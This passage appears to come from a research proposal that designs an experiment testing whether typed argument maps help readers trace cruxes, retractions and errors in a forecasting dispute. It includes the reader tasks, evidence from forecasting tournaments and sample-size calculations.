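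The testers need to know the right answers, so they should write the dispute themselves or adapt a real one. The dispute over compute bottlenecks, including the invented survey, would work well. Readers would have four tasks:

- **Find the crux.** Two invented experts say which claims they accept. The reader has to choose the claim that would change one expert's conclusion if they settled it.
- **Trace a retraction.** The reader learns that the one-third ratio for research compute was wrong, and marks every claim that has lost its justification. The score is the share of these claims that the reader finds, minus the share of other claims that the reader marks by mistake. Someone who marks everything scores zero.
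- **Spot an error.** Every version misreports the same study, and the reader can consult the original. This tests whether a tidy map makes people less careful.
- **Make forecasts.** The reader estimates the probability of related events that will happen or fail to happen within a few months.

Forecast accuracy will probably be the hardest outcome to improve measurably. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people and 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, about three years after the tournament began. Superforecasters and domain experts were equally accurate overall. If groups with such different backgrounds forecast equally well, half an hour with a map is unlikely to make a measurable difference to accuracy.

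The testers could also score the reasons people give for their forecasts, which doesn't require waiting for the outcomes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used a language model to do this and found a correlation of 0.19 between explanation quality and forecast accuracy. Explanation quality therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, so the scores can supplement the forecasts but not replace them.

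The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect size. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. If d is 0.5, the formula gives about 63 people per group, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation raises this to 64. Three versions would need 192 people and four would need 256. Wang and colleagues had to exclude 19 of their 223 participants, so recruiting about 70 per group would be safer.

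An effect of half a standard deviation may be too optimistic for the labels alone. Cullen and colleagues found an effect of 0.71 after 12 weeks of teaching, while these readers would get a short tutorial. Detecting an effect of 0.25 would take about 250 people per group. The testers would also need more people if they planned two main comparisons, such as typed map against prose and typed map against unlabelled map. Detecting an effect of 0.5 would then take about 78 people per group to keep the overall false-alarm risk at 5%.

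Experts are much harder to recruit in such numbers. The adversarial collaboration had only 22 participants. Each expert could instead use two versions, each on a different dispute, in random order. If people's scores on the two disputes correlate at 0.5, comparing the versions takes about 34 people in total instead of 128. But someone who has just used a typed map may look for the same relations in prose, which would make the map seem less useful than it is.

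Comparing the typed and unlabelled maps on the retraction task would be most informative, because labels should help readers most when they trace which claims rely on a failed study. If readers do equally well with both maps, labelling the links may still be worthwhile for software that traces these dependences, but readers would not need to see the labels.
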